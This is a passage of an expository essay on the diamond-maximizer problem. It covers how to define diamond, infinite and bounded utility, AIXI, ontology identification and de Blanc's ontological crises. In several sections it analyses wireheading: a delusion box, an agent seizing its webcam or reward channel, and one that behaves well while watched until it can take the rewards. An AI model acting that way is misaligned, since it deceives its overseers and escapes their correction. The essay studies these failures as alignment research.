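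Prohibiting the bad option often doesn't solve the problem, because the next-best option is usually very similar. A ban on liquid carbon might lead to a glassy solid in which most atoms have four neighbours but aren't arranged in a regular pattern. Arbital suggests a more conservative approach, in which the programmer specifies a safe set of cases instead of excluding bad ones from a very large set. The definition could count only carbon that closely matches a natural diamond in structure, temperature and pressure. It would need a few more numbers, but it would exclude lonsdaleite, BC8 and molten carbon together.

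Meeting Yudkowsky's proviso therefore takes more than precision. A programmer can tell that a rule is precise by reading it, but to know that its highest-scoring outcome is diamond, they need some confidence about every arrangement of matter that an agent could produce. A definition that meets the proviso may still be very short, even if it takes a lot of work to find.

The proviso matters less for predicting what training will produce. Maximising the amount of carbon with four close neighbours, molten or not, is about as simple an outcome goal as maximising diamond. People who wanted diamonds would be disappointed, but the argument that training favours simple outcome goals doesn't require training to produce the goal they wanted.

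### As much as possible, for how long?

The Minkowskian interval along an object's path is its proper time, the time that a clock travelling with it would show. If an object moves at a steady speed v for a time t on a stationary observer's clock, its proper time is

τ = t × √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 0.6c the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. Over ten years, each atom in a stationary diamond earns ten years of credit, and each atom in a diamond travelling at 0.6c earns eight.

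Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how long a diamond's journey took, but they all calculate the same proper time, so the programmer doesn't have to choose one observer's clock. Using proper time also gives the agent a reason to slow its diamonds down. Gravity slows clocks too, so a diamond near a black hole adds less to the agent's score than one in empty space. "Minkowskian" strictly refers to spacetime without gravity, so a full definition would need the more general formula.

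Whether the definition counts time matters more than how it measures time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a hundred atoms for one year count as much as one atom for a hundred years, so the agent has reason to start early and to protect what it has made. If only the amount on some final date counted, the agent could spend centuries building factories and convert everything at the last moment. If only the peak amount counted, it would have no reason to protect the diamonds after that peak. All three rules are reasonable readings of "as much diamond as possible".

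The definition also has to specify which region of space the total covers. A universal history includes diamonds that formed before the agent existed and diamonds too far away for it ever to reach. These normally cancel out, because they add the same amount to every option. But if the universe is infinite and has diamonds throughout, the total is infinite whatever the agent does, so every option ties.

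One solution is to count only the region that the agent can affect. Infinite time can cause the same problem there, since making one or two new diamonds a year forever gives an infinite total either way. The programmer could compare running totals instead, so that two a year ranks higher because it is ahead from the first year on. This rule gives no answer when two options keep overtaking each other forever.

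An agent with unlimited time may also have no best plan. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a utility function under which an agent should eventually take a certain action, but always does better by waiting one more step. Suppose a diamond maximizer's factories double in number every year until it turns them into diamond, and only the final amount of diamond counts. Waiting another year always doubles that amount, but waiting forever produces nothing. A best plan does exist if the agent discounts later diamonds steeply enough or eventually runs out of matter for new factories.

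### Unlimited utility and risk

A different problem arises from possibilities that are very unlikely but involve enormous amounts of diamond. AIXI, an idealized agent from theoretical computer science, assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, and less to those that take longer programs to describe. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that, for agents of this kind, a computable utility function has a well-defined expected value if and only if it is bounded, meaning its values stay within fixed limits.

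The average for an action is a sum over all the hypotheses h, each weighted by its probability:

expected utility = Σ p(h) × U(h).

Suppose a hypothesis with an n-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, which is roughly one in a billion at 30 bits. The largest number that an n-bit program can print grows faster than any computable function of n. So if utility is unbounded, infinitely many hypotheses have utilities large enough to outweigh their tiny probabilities. Each contributes at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility sum, so the sum doesn't converge to a finite value.

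More evidence doesn't remove the problem. De Blanc's extreme hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed and differ only in what they predict for actions it hasn't tried. Under some hypothesis, the next lever will produce an unimaginable quantity of diamond, however many levers the agent has already pulled.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to agents that act repeatedly. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every plan is infinite or undefined, so the agent can't use it to choose between plans. The theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compared to caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than the people themselves. A diamond maximizer's utility depends on how many diamonds exist, whether or not it perceives them, so the theorem doesn't directly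 apply. De Blanc thought the argument might extend to other kinds of utility function, and the reasoning about short programs and gigantic numbers suggests that it could extend to one that counts diamonds.

De Blanc listed several ways out, including considering fewer hypotheses, but thought the simplest might be to use a bounded utility function. For an amount of diamond D, one such function is

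U = D / (D + S),

where S is a scale that the programmer chooses. Utility rises with every extra atom but never reaches 1. The choice of S determines how the agent treats risk. Suppose it can have an amount S for certain, or take an even chance of 9S or nothing. The certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so it plays safe. If the programmer had made the scale a hundred times larger, the same amounts of diamond would be worth about 0.010 for certain and 0.041 on the gamble, and it would gamble. Both agents want as much diamond as possible.

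Quantum measure can also change the choice. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a combination of alternatives, each with a weight, or measure. On the many-worlds interpretation, each alternative happens in its own branch. A natural rule is to multiply the amount of diamond in each branch by the branch's weight. If utility is proportional to the amount of diamond, this gives the same result as treating the weights as ordinary chances.

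Two agents with the same definition of diamond and the same cautious utility function can choose differently if one applies the function before averaging across quantum branches and the other applies it after. Suppose utility is the square root of the amount of diamond, and the choice is between 100 units for certain and a quantum coin toss for 225 units or none. The certain option has a utility of 10. An agent that takes the square root in each branch and then averages gives the toss a utility of 7.5 and declines it. An agent that averages the diamond across branches first gets 112.5 units, whose square root is about 10.6, and accepts the toss.

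### How much these choices cost

One reply is that these additions are short compared with the physics in a definition that starts from quarks. Choosing a cut-off for bonds, a region, a scale for risk and so on might take ten decisions at about 10 bits each, or 100 bits in total. "Any crisp definition will do" also seems to apply even better here than it does to bonds, because a maximizer is trying to make diamond whether it is cautious or reckless, and whether it counts proper time or the final stock.

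This reply is largely right, with two exceptions. First, some precise rules give the agent no usable goal, because every option ties or because it is always better to wait, so the programmer has to check for that as well as for wrong materials. Second, 100 bits is small only compared with a long definition. If a system already has the concept of diamond and needs about twenty bits to pick it out, the choices about time, space and risk would be most of what remains to be specified. A system that acquired its goal in training might never represent these choices separately, but might act in ways that amount to making them.

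A goal about single actions avoids many of the questions. An agent that does what its operator asks, one request at a time, doesn't need to add anything up across galaxies or compare infinite futures. Arbital mentions imitation-based agents, which try to match a reference human's immediate behaviour and don't optimize a utility function. Such an agent may still have to weigh hypotheses about which action is right. But if it scores each action between 0 and 1, no hypothesis can contribute more than its own probability, so the sum in de Blanc's argument converges.

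The advantage disappears if the agent tries to obey as much as possible. An agent that maximizes the number of requests it fulfils over all time has to choose a period, an attitude to risk and a way of comparing infinite totals, just as a diamond maximizer does. It might also persuade its operator to make millions of trivial requests. Similarly, an agent that wants to minimize the total number of lies it ever tells might lie today to avoid telling five lies next year, while one that judges each action separately would not.

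Outcome goals can also avoid these questions by being limited in scope. "Have one diamond on this table by Friday" covers a single object, place and date, and its utility can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the agent doesn't need a rule for adding up diamond over all of space and time. It still needs to know what diamond is, and it might take extreme measures to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

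## Why can an ideal reasoner not simply be told to make diamonds?

A programmer who has settled all these questions and defined diamond still has to put the definition into an agent. Yudkowsky's problem allows unlimited computing power, so the natural candidate is AIXI, the idealized agent mentioned earlier, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. However, AIXI's design has no place for such a definition.

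### How AIXI works

AIXI deals with the world in turns. Each turn it takes an action and receives an observation, part of which is a reward between 0 and 1. To choose an action, it goes through four steps:

1. It considers every program that takes a list of actions and prints a list of observations. Each program is a hypothesis about what produces AIXI's inputs.
2. It discards the programs that would have printed something different from what it has observed so far.
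3. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more.
4. It uses these weights to calculate the average future reward for each action, assuming that it will also choose well on later turns, and takes the action with the highest average.

The formula below follows Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Let h be the history so far, ha the same history followed by action a, and hao that history followed by observation o. Then

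ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over the programs q that fit h,

V(ha) = Σ ξ(o | ha) × V(hao), summed over the possible observations o,

V(h) = r(h) + the largest V(ha) for any action a.

Here r(h) is the latest reward, and ξ(o | ha) is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that predict o. The calculation covers a fixed number of future turns, and AIXI takes the action with the largest V(ha).

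For example, suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one turn left, AIXI can press a red button or a blue one. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.5 for red and 0.3 for blue, and the longer one predicts 0 for red and 1 for blue. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 for red and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 for blue, so AIXI presses blue.

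The first three steps are a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. He later proved that its predictions converge on the true probabilities in any computable environment. No real computer could run AIXI, but Yudkowsky's problem doesn't require that one could.

### Why the goal can mention only inputs

AIXI's reward arrives through its sensors. A programmer could replace that reward with any other function of the inputs, such as one that returns 1 whenever the webcam shows a diamond. But a function that counts actual diamonds would have to find them in each of AIXI's hypotheses about the world, which are arbitrary programs.

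Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains that the only part of such a program whose meaning we know is its output, which has to match the bits from the webcam. One program might contain a model of every atom in the room, in a format nobody has seen before. Another might predict the webcam equally well by simulating a huge universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and tries to guess the next bit. To count diamonds in this second hypothesis, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, read its thoughts and locate its nearest concept to "diamond". Even then, the count would be available only if the civilization had already worked out how much diamond there is around AIXI.

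*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also uses diamond to show the mismatch. The goal is about carbon atoms, but AIXI has to evaluate a program together with a list of actions and observations. Ontology identification here means finding the program's representation of atoms.

Rewarding AIXI for seeing pictures of diamonds doesn't solve this, because it could build a helper that takes over the webcam and shows it those pictures forever. Soares gives a similar example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces, so it puts a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens.

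Having people hand out the rewards doesn't solve the problem either. They could punish the agent whenever they caught it tampering, but a capable enough agent would behave well while it looked for a way to take control of the rewards permanently. Soares argues more generally that a reward maximizer achieves the intended goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward, which is hard to guarantee because designers can't foresee every shortcut. He cites a 2002 experiment in which an automated search that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

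### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalize this kind of shortcut. Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can choose what it observes. An agent that maximizes reward can set the box to report a reward of 1 on every turn.

Let p be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), because no reward is higher than 1. The agent will therefore use the box once

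p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The reasoner needs to be 67 per cent sure that the box exists if it can earn 0.5 a turn without the box, and 91 per cent sure if it can earn 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that it can explore until it is sure enough.

They argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent that wants to see a particular sequence of observations can have the box produce it, and one that wants to predict its inputs correctly can use the box to make them monotonous. Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible would not use the box constantly, because it learns little from observations it created itself. An agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds seeks particular observations, so it would use the box.

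### Basing utility on the model

People care about things they can't currently observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He thinks they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from his mental picture of them. He proposes that an agent should likewise learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from that model.

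His first example is a world with three on-off switches, s, r and v. Each turn, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. Switch s comes on if exactly one of r and v was on, except that one time in a hundred it does the opposite. The agent can see s and v, but it also has a delusion box, which replaces what it sees of both with whatever values it chooses. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess matches r, "the environment variable that is not observed".

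When the agent doesn't use the box, it usually sees a repeating cycle of seven steps. Two switches have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the agent infers that there must be a third switch. The phrase in its goal now refers to r, which the agent has never seen. Using the box would hide s and v and make the agent's guesses about r less accurate, so it doesn't use it.

A diamond maximizer of this kind would have no reason to feed its webcam fake images, because they wouldn't add any diamonds to its model of the world and would make it harder to find carbon. But it would still need an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard illustrates this with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

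It is harder to make the goal refer to the right part of the model. The description "the variable that is not observed" worked because the learned model had only three variables and exactly one fitted it. Hibbard says a description may fit nothing, or several things. He thinks human designers will usually know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that fit. But he assumes the agent will have algorithms for matching descriptions to its model, and doesn't discuss how they would work. For a diamond maximizer, that matching is the ontology identification problem.

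### AIXI-atomic

Arbital also considers restricting the hypotheses to a format that the programmers can read. In its example, programmers in about 1900 know about atoms but not nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes of classical atoms. It describes each universe in something like the chemist's language from earlier, where carbon atoms are "type 6", so the one-line count of diamond can serve as its utility function.

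In Arbital's example, the programmers can adjust their classical physics to reproduce everything they have observed, their computer is indestructible, and they have a rule for working out what the webcam would show in any simulated universe. These simplifications let AIXI-atomic calculate how much diamond to expect from any action.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* notes that AIXI's success depends on the true world being among its hypotheses. AIXI-atomic doesn't meet this condition, because the real universe isn't made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics, so the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating a quantum world and controlling the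 webcam.

If this hypothesis were true, the diamonds on Earth would be data in the giant computer's memory, and only diamonds in the universe outside the simulation would count. AIXI-atomic would therefore choose its actions to make more diamonds there. Arbital says it isn't obvious how AIXI-atomic would behave. Perhaps it would try to send messages to whoever built the computer. We have no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamond.

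Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), describes a man whose goal is to find his sister when he doesn't have one. AIXI-atomic is in a similar position, except that it can never find out that what it is looking for doesn't exist.

### Zero probability and constant utility

One might think that AIXI-atomic has a perfectly good goal and merely holds false beliefs. But an agent with true beliefs and a different goal could behave in exactly the same way. Suppose an agent is almost certain that the universe is made of quarks, and its utility function gives every quark universe the same value c, whatever happens there. Its expected utility for an action a is

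P(atoms) × E(U | a, atoms) + P(quarks) × c.

The second term is the same for every action, and P(atoms) multiplies the first term equally for every action, so neither affects the ranking. Suppose that P(quarks) is 0.999999, c is 5, and two plans would produce 3 and 2 units of diamond in an atomic universe. Their expected utilities are 4.999998 and 4.999997, so the agent chooses the first plan. It would make the same choice if it gave quark universes no probability.

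Arbital concludes that AIXI-atomic's goal in effect covers only diamond made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that have no parts. This is because the programmers limited the agent to hypotheses with fundamental carbon, even though they didn't write that restriction into the utility function.

The single line of code is therefore only part of the goal's description. It is short because the programmers had already decided by hand that the world is made of atoms, that type 6 is carbon, and that every atom comes with a list of its bonds. AIXI doesn't have this fixed ontology, so it can represent many more possible worlds, but the line of code can't run on AIXI's hypotheses. A one-line obedience goal written in an office vocabulary would have the same problem if the best explanation of the evidence didn't fit that vocabulary.

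Programmers today could use a format based on quantum fields. The definition of diamond would be longer, but the agent wouldn't fail for the same reason as AIXI-atomic. It might still fail if something else turns out to underlie quantum fields. Arbital points out that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and says that a design relying on today's physics should at least clearly label that physics as an assumption.

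### Making the hypotheses readable

AIXI's hypotheses are general, but we can't read them. AIXI-atomic uses readable hypotheses, but none of them describes the real world. Arbital suggests looking for a "transparent prior", a language that can express an explanation for any computable stream of inputs. Every explanation in this language would consist of objects, causes and categories that a program can list. The hope is that the best explanation of our world would already include diamond, perhaps as category 803,844. That depends on whether good world models share our categories, and Arbital doesn't supply the language.

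Dynamic Bayesian networks, which Hibbard used in his example, are a possible starting point. They consist of variables and arrows showing how each variable affects others from one moment to the next. They are very general, and the arrows give a clear meaning to phrases like "the cause of this picture". However, the network may have no natural way to represent our world except by simulating a computer that runs some other program. A utility function that searched the variables for diamonds would then fail much as AIXI-atomic's did.

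Another suggestion is to give the agent a multi-level map of the world. An engineer thinks about an aeroplane's wings when studying lift and about atoms when studying corrosion, and knows that the wings are made of atoms without picturing each one. An agent with such a map could attach its goal to diamond at whatever level it normally thinks about diamond. But when Arbital's page appeared, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even with infinite computing power. Arbital says that even a theory of two-level maps would be major progress. Keeping the goal attached when the map changes would be a further problem.

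### Finding diamond in a readable model

Even in a readable model, the categories would probably have numbers instead of English names, so the agent would still need a way to find the one for diamond. It could search by structure, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. Arbital's example is roughly a search for things made of six of one kind of part, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron.

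To write this search, the programmer has to guess how the model will represent an atom. The search would miss carbon atoms in a model that treats their electrons as one cloud instead of six separate parts. It might also match a detailed simulation of a diamond on a chemist's computer, because the simulation has the same structure as a real diamond.

Alternatively, the programmer could show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and tell it to value whatever caused them. But every picture has many causes, including the diamond, the lamp that lit it and the photographer's decision to take the picture, so the instruction could mean making more diamonds, more lamps or more photographers. Arbital also mentions a stranger problem, "Christiano's hack". If the agent can reason about distant superintelligences, one of them could decide to simulate many agents just like this one. The agent couldn't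 tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might conclude that the superintelligence was the most probable cause of its pictures.

When a search finds several candidates, the agent could treat them as uncertain and pursue a mixture. Arbital suggests that it ask the programmers instead, especially if the candidates call for different plans. But the agent then has to know who the programmers are. If its goal system describes them as people made of carbon atoms and its model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem identifying programmers as it has identifying diamonds. Defining them as whoever sends messages through a certain channel would give the agent an incentive to take over the channel. Arbital suggests looking for the agents that caused the AI's code, which may be easier to find than most things, but finding them also requires a readable causal model.

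The programmers could also search the model by hand and mark the diamond category. They would not need an automatic search, but they might have to repeat the work after every major change to the model. Pärnpuu says that designers of the systems of his time avoided the whole problem by keeping control of how the system represented the world. That stops working if the system changes its model without its designers, or faster than they can follow.

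Pärnpuu argues that the term "ontology identification" covers several problems of varying difficulty. Sometimes the new model describes the same things in more detail, as when subatomic physics replaced atomic theory, and sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. If he is right, a structural search might work for diamond but fail for goals that depend on social context.

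### Goals about computations

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, reject another option, which is to let each hypothesis include its own translation from its physics into the vocabulary of the goal. The agent could then consider any physics and still count diamonds. Their objection is that once a hypothesis contains a word like "paperclip", very little extra code is needed to make the laws of physics depend on paperclips. They give the example of a law that doubles one of the basic constants of physics if all the paperclips are red. With "paperclip" already available, this law is short and the agent has to take it seriously, whereas it would be extremely complicated to state in terms of particles and the agent would give it almost no probability.

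One proposal is to state goals in terms of computations. A laptop and an abacus can both add 2 and 3 despite having little in common physically, and universes with different physics can likewise run some of the same programs. Each of the agent's hypotheses specifies a set of physical states and how they relate to what programs output. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the physics runs. Utility depends on those computations, so the programmer doesn't have to know whether the world is made of atoms or quantum fields. For a diamond maximizer, according to the proposal, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines diamond.

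"Infra-Bayesian" refers to a version of probability theory in which an agent can leave some questions without a definite probability. AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of an agent that has a hypothesis about the even-numbered bits in a sequence but no idea about the odd ones. Kosoy explains in a comment on the original post that the theory needs this kind of uncertainty because, if the agent already knows what a program outputs, the answer to whether the universe runs that program is always trivially yes.

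The approach is also meant to account for real agents being part of the world, a problem that Yudkowsky's easier version sets aside. Soares illustrates the problem with a limited form of AIXI that considers only programs taking at most t steps per turn. Checking all these programs takes the agent more than t steps, so any world that contains the agent must also take more than t steps, and the agent gives every such world zero probability. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) is a recent example of work on prediction by agents that are part of the world. Reflective oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves.

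Kosoy says that infra-Bayesian physicalism solves ontology identification by asserting that facts about computations are the correct ontology. People chose this ontology in advance, as they did the list of atoms in AIXI-atomic, but it is much safer because it doesn't assume any particular physics. This ontology makes the diamond goal longer, since the programmer has to provide a program for the physics that defines diamond and not just a line that counts atoms. It also seems to imply that an exact enough computer simulation of a diamond counts as much as a real one, so an agent with this goal might build computers and no diamonds.

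The original theory also required that running more computations never makes things worse. This makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, but many people can imagine worse ones. The requirement is not a problem for a diamond maximizer, because no outcome is worse for it than having no diamond. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that drop the requirement, which it describes as the biggest limitation of the earlier version. The theory remains abstract. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies it to physics, calls the framework "still somewhat tentative".

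### Is diamond a misleading example?

A commenter on Arbital's page thinks the problem is partly an artefact of the example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say what diamond is in that model. The commenter thinks this approach won't work for diamond, and even more obviously won't work for anything people really care about. In the commenter's view, a more promising agent would learn from experience what "diamond" or "programmer" refers to, and could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. The commenter says the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to reach the same objection independently.

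This is a good objection to treating AIXI-atomic as a forecast, because nobody expects to build advanced AI by listing the types of atoms. It also fits current systems, which learn their concepts from data. But learning what "diamond" refers to doesn't by itself make an agent want diamonds, and a reward for correct answers about diamonds is still just an input. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world seems to be a real problem.

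## What becomes of a goal when the world model is replaced?

An agent that keeps learning may eventually replace its whole world model with a better one. If its goal refers to things that exist only in the old model, the agent has an ontological crisis and can't plan until it works out what the goal means in the new model. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, that definition no longer applies to anything.

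AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns only its inputs, and the set of possible inputs stays the same when its world model changes. De Blanc wants an agent to have a goal about the world itself, so he looks for a systematic way to translate a utility function from one model to another.

### Matching the states of two models

The method works on finite-state models, which have a fixed list of hidden states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation, which depends only on the state.

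Suppose the programmer has assigned a utility to every state of the old model, O₀, and the agent now prefers a new model, O₁, whose states have no utilities. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over the old ones. The utility of a new state j is then the average utility of the old states i that it corresponds to:

U₁(j) = Σ φ(i, j) × U₀(i), summed over the old states i.

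The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the states' labels. If the models are identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close to doing so.

He therefore adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. With both maps, either model can stand in for the other. Predicting the effect of an action in the new model by way of the old one takes three steps:

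1. Translate the current state into old states, using φ.
2. Look up the action's effect in the old model.
3. Translate the result back into new states, using φ⁻¹.

The maps are good if this prediction is close to the new model's own, if the same works in the other direction, and if the two models lead the agent to expect the same observations. De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q), a standard measure of how badly the probabilities in Q approximate the true ones in P. If one outcome is certain in P and has probability q in Q, the divergence is log₂(1/q) bits. That is 0 if q is 1, 1 bit if q is a half, and infinite if q is 0. He adds up the divergences over all the states and picks the two maps that minimize

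Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms. This must be a mistake, because the table sizes don't match, and de Blanc's description in words agrees with the terms above.

### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but stays where it is if it tries to walk past either end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four squares have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

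A simple search started from random maps and kept making small improvements until none was left to make. It ended up with different maps on different runs. The best of ten runs gave this result:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, which is what de Blanc thinks most people would expect.

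The map in the other direction is messier. Old square 2 becomes new square 2 with probability 0.715 and new square 3 with probability 0.270, and old square 3 becomes new square 4 with probability 0.715 and new square 3 with probability 0.283. An agent that moves right from new square 2 is certain to reach new square 3. In the translated prediction, new square 2 becomes old square 2, the move leads to old square 3, and translating back gives new square 3 a probability of only 0.283. This entry adds log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits, to the total. The total can't be zero, because four squares can't reproduce the behaviour of five.

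De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is a fair description of the old squares, where the two middle ones return to themselves about 85 per cent of the time, but the middle square of the new corridor does so only 28 per cent of the time.

The goal carried over cleanly because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. A map that treated new square 4 as the old right end would predict the wrong observation there and incur an infinite penalty. If the goal had instead been to stand on old square 2, the same map would give new square 2 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of 0.503. The second number comes from the search, since nothing in the old goal implied that the third square of a longer corridor is about half as good as the second.

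De Blanc admits that even the original goal allows, at a stretch, a second reading in which the agent stops one square short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same square in the old corridor but not in the new one.

The averaging formula also prevents any new state from scoring higher than the best old one, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If a diamond maximizer's old model had room for at most a million diamonds, and it discovers that the universe is twice as big, it has no reason to make a second million, although "as much diamond as possible" seems to include them.

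De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it covers only one class of models, and concedes that no computer could handle it for large models. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if a model is continuous. He hoped mainly to get other people working on the problem. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical questions that looking for an algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which model one treats as the truth.

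In practice an agent would rarely have to search for a map blindly, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. For instance, the formulas of relativity give almost exactly Newton's answers for anything that moves slowly. Knowing this relationship makes the search much easier, but it doesn't help with cases where the old theory had no answer.

### Which agents have the problem

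An agent can never have an ontological crisis if its probabilities and utilities both use a single vocabulary from the start. No evidence can make it abandon that vocabulary, because every hypothesis it can consider is written in it. It either explains new evidence in the old terms or becomes more and more confused. Its utility function still applies in both cases, though perhaps no longer to what the programmers had in mind. AIXI-atomic was an agent of this type, and it explained quantum experiments by imagining a giant computer made of classical atoms.

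This is a fair objection to assuming that every learning agent will go through the crisis, and de Blanc's practical suggestion comes close to accepting it. He imagines an agent that spreads its probability over many ontologies. The programmer writes a utility function for one of them, and a program translates it to all the others before the agent starts running. This agent never faces a crisis because it has a complete utility function from the beginning, but that function includes any mistakes made in the translation.

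The crisis therefore applies to agents that state their goal in the terms of one world model and then change to another they had no translation for. One of Pärnpuu's examples is a program that analyses gene sequences, reads about new discoveries on the internet, and revises its model of what a gene is, while its designers still want the same analysis. He thinks the problem remains in some form even for systems that are free to change their goals, since they still need a dependable connection between their current goal and what they do.

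An agent's world model can change without a revolution in physics. According to Arbital, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what they are really made of. An agent that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to might adjust automatically, as the commenter on Arbital's page expected, but it would reach a unique answer only if its earlier learning was enough to determine one.

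### Does carbon-14 count?

Utility rebinding means restating a utility function in the terms of a new model so that it still concerns the same things. When a diamond maximizer that believed in indivisible atoms learns about nuclei, common sense suggests it should decide that a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons all along, and count those. Arbital reports that nobody had even a candidate formula for producing this behaviour. De Blanc's method is arguably a candidate, but only for very small models.

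Common sense also soon fails to settle what counts as carbon. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but a carbon-14 nucleus has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,730 years. Yudkowsky's definition counts carbon-14, but an agent that didn't know about neutrons couldn't have had a utility function that mentioned them. Its old utility function counted atoms of type 6, and the agent now has to decide whether carbon-14 is one of them.

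Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning whether we should care about chimpanzees as we care about people. We are used to valuing whole human minds. Then we learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Their brains have a similar architecture to ours but a smaller frontal cortex, and they can plan and feel empathy but have no recursive language. Even if we knew every such fact, we would still have to decide how much to care. Any rule that restates "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities either includes chimpanzees or excludes them, so whoever writes the rule answers a moral question, perhaps without noticing.

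People weigh many considerations in that decision, such as suffering, kinship, fairness and consistency with how they treat infants. A hand-written diamond maximizer's whole goal was a line of code about type 6, which gives it no reason to include or exclude carbon-14. Whether carbon-14 counts therefore depends on the rule its programmers wrote for changing models, or on some accident of how the new model is organized.

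*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle about methods that would learn a concept from a narrow set of examples and then apply it correctly everywhere. If applying the concept correctly requires an understanding of our values, but the examples contain only people's answers to objective questions, it is unclear where the information about values would come from. One reply in the discussion is that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists. If there is no true boundary for carbon-14, that assumption is false and the method just picks a boundary.

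Deciding whether carbon-14 counts as diamond material adds only about one bit to the goal's description, because it is a yes-or-no question. But that bit wasn't in the original goal, however carefully the programmer wrote it, and the original vocabulary had no words for it. Arbital suggests separating this part of the problem from the rest. An agent could first make sure that its goal still covers the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and then identify the doubtful ones and ask about them.

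### How people cope

People's values have the same problem. Wei Dai (2012) illustrates the problem in *Ontological crisis in humans* with an imagined robot that collects loose change around its owner's house. The robot's world model consists of everyday objects. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the robot crashes because its utility function expects a list of objects with shapes and colours.

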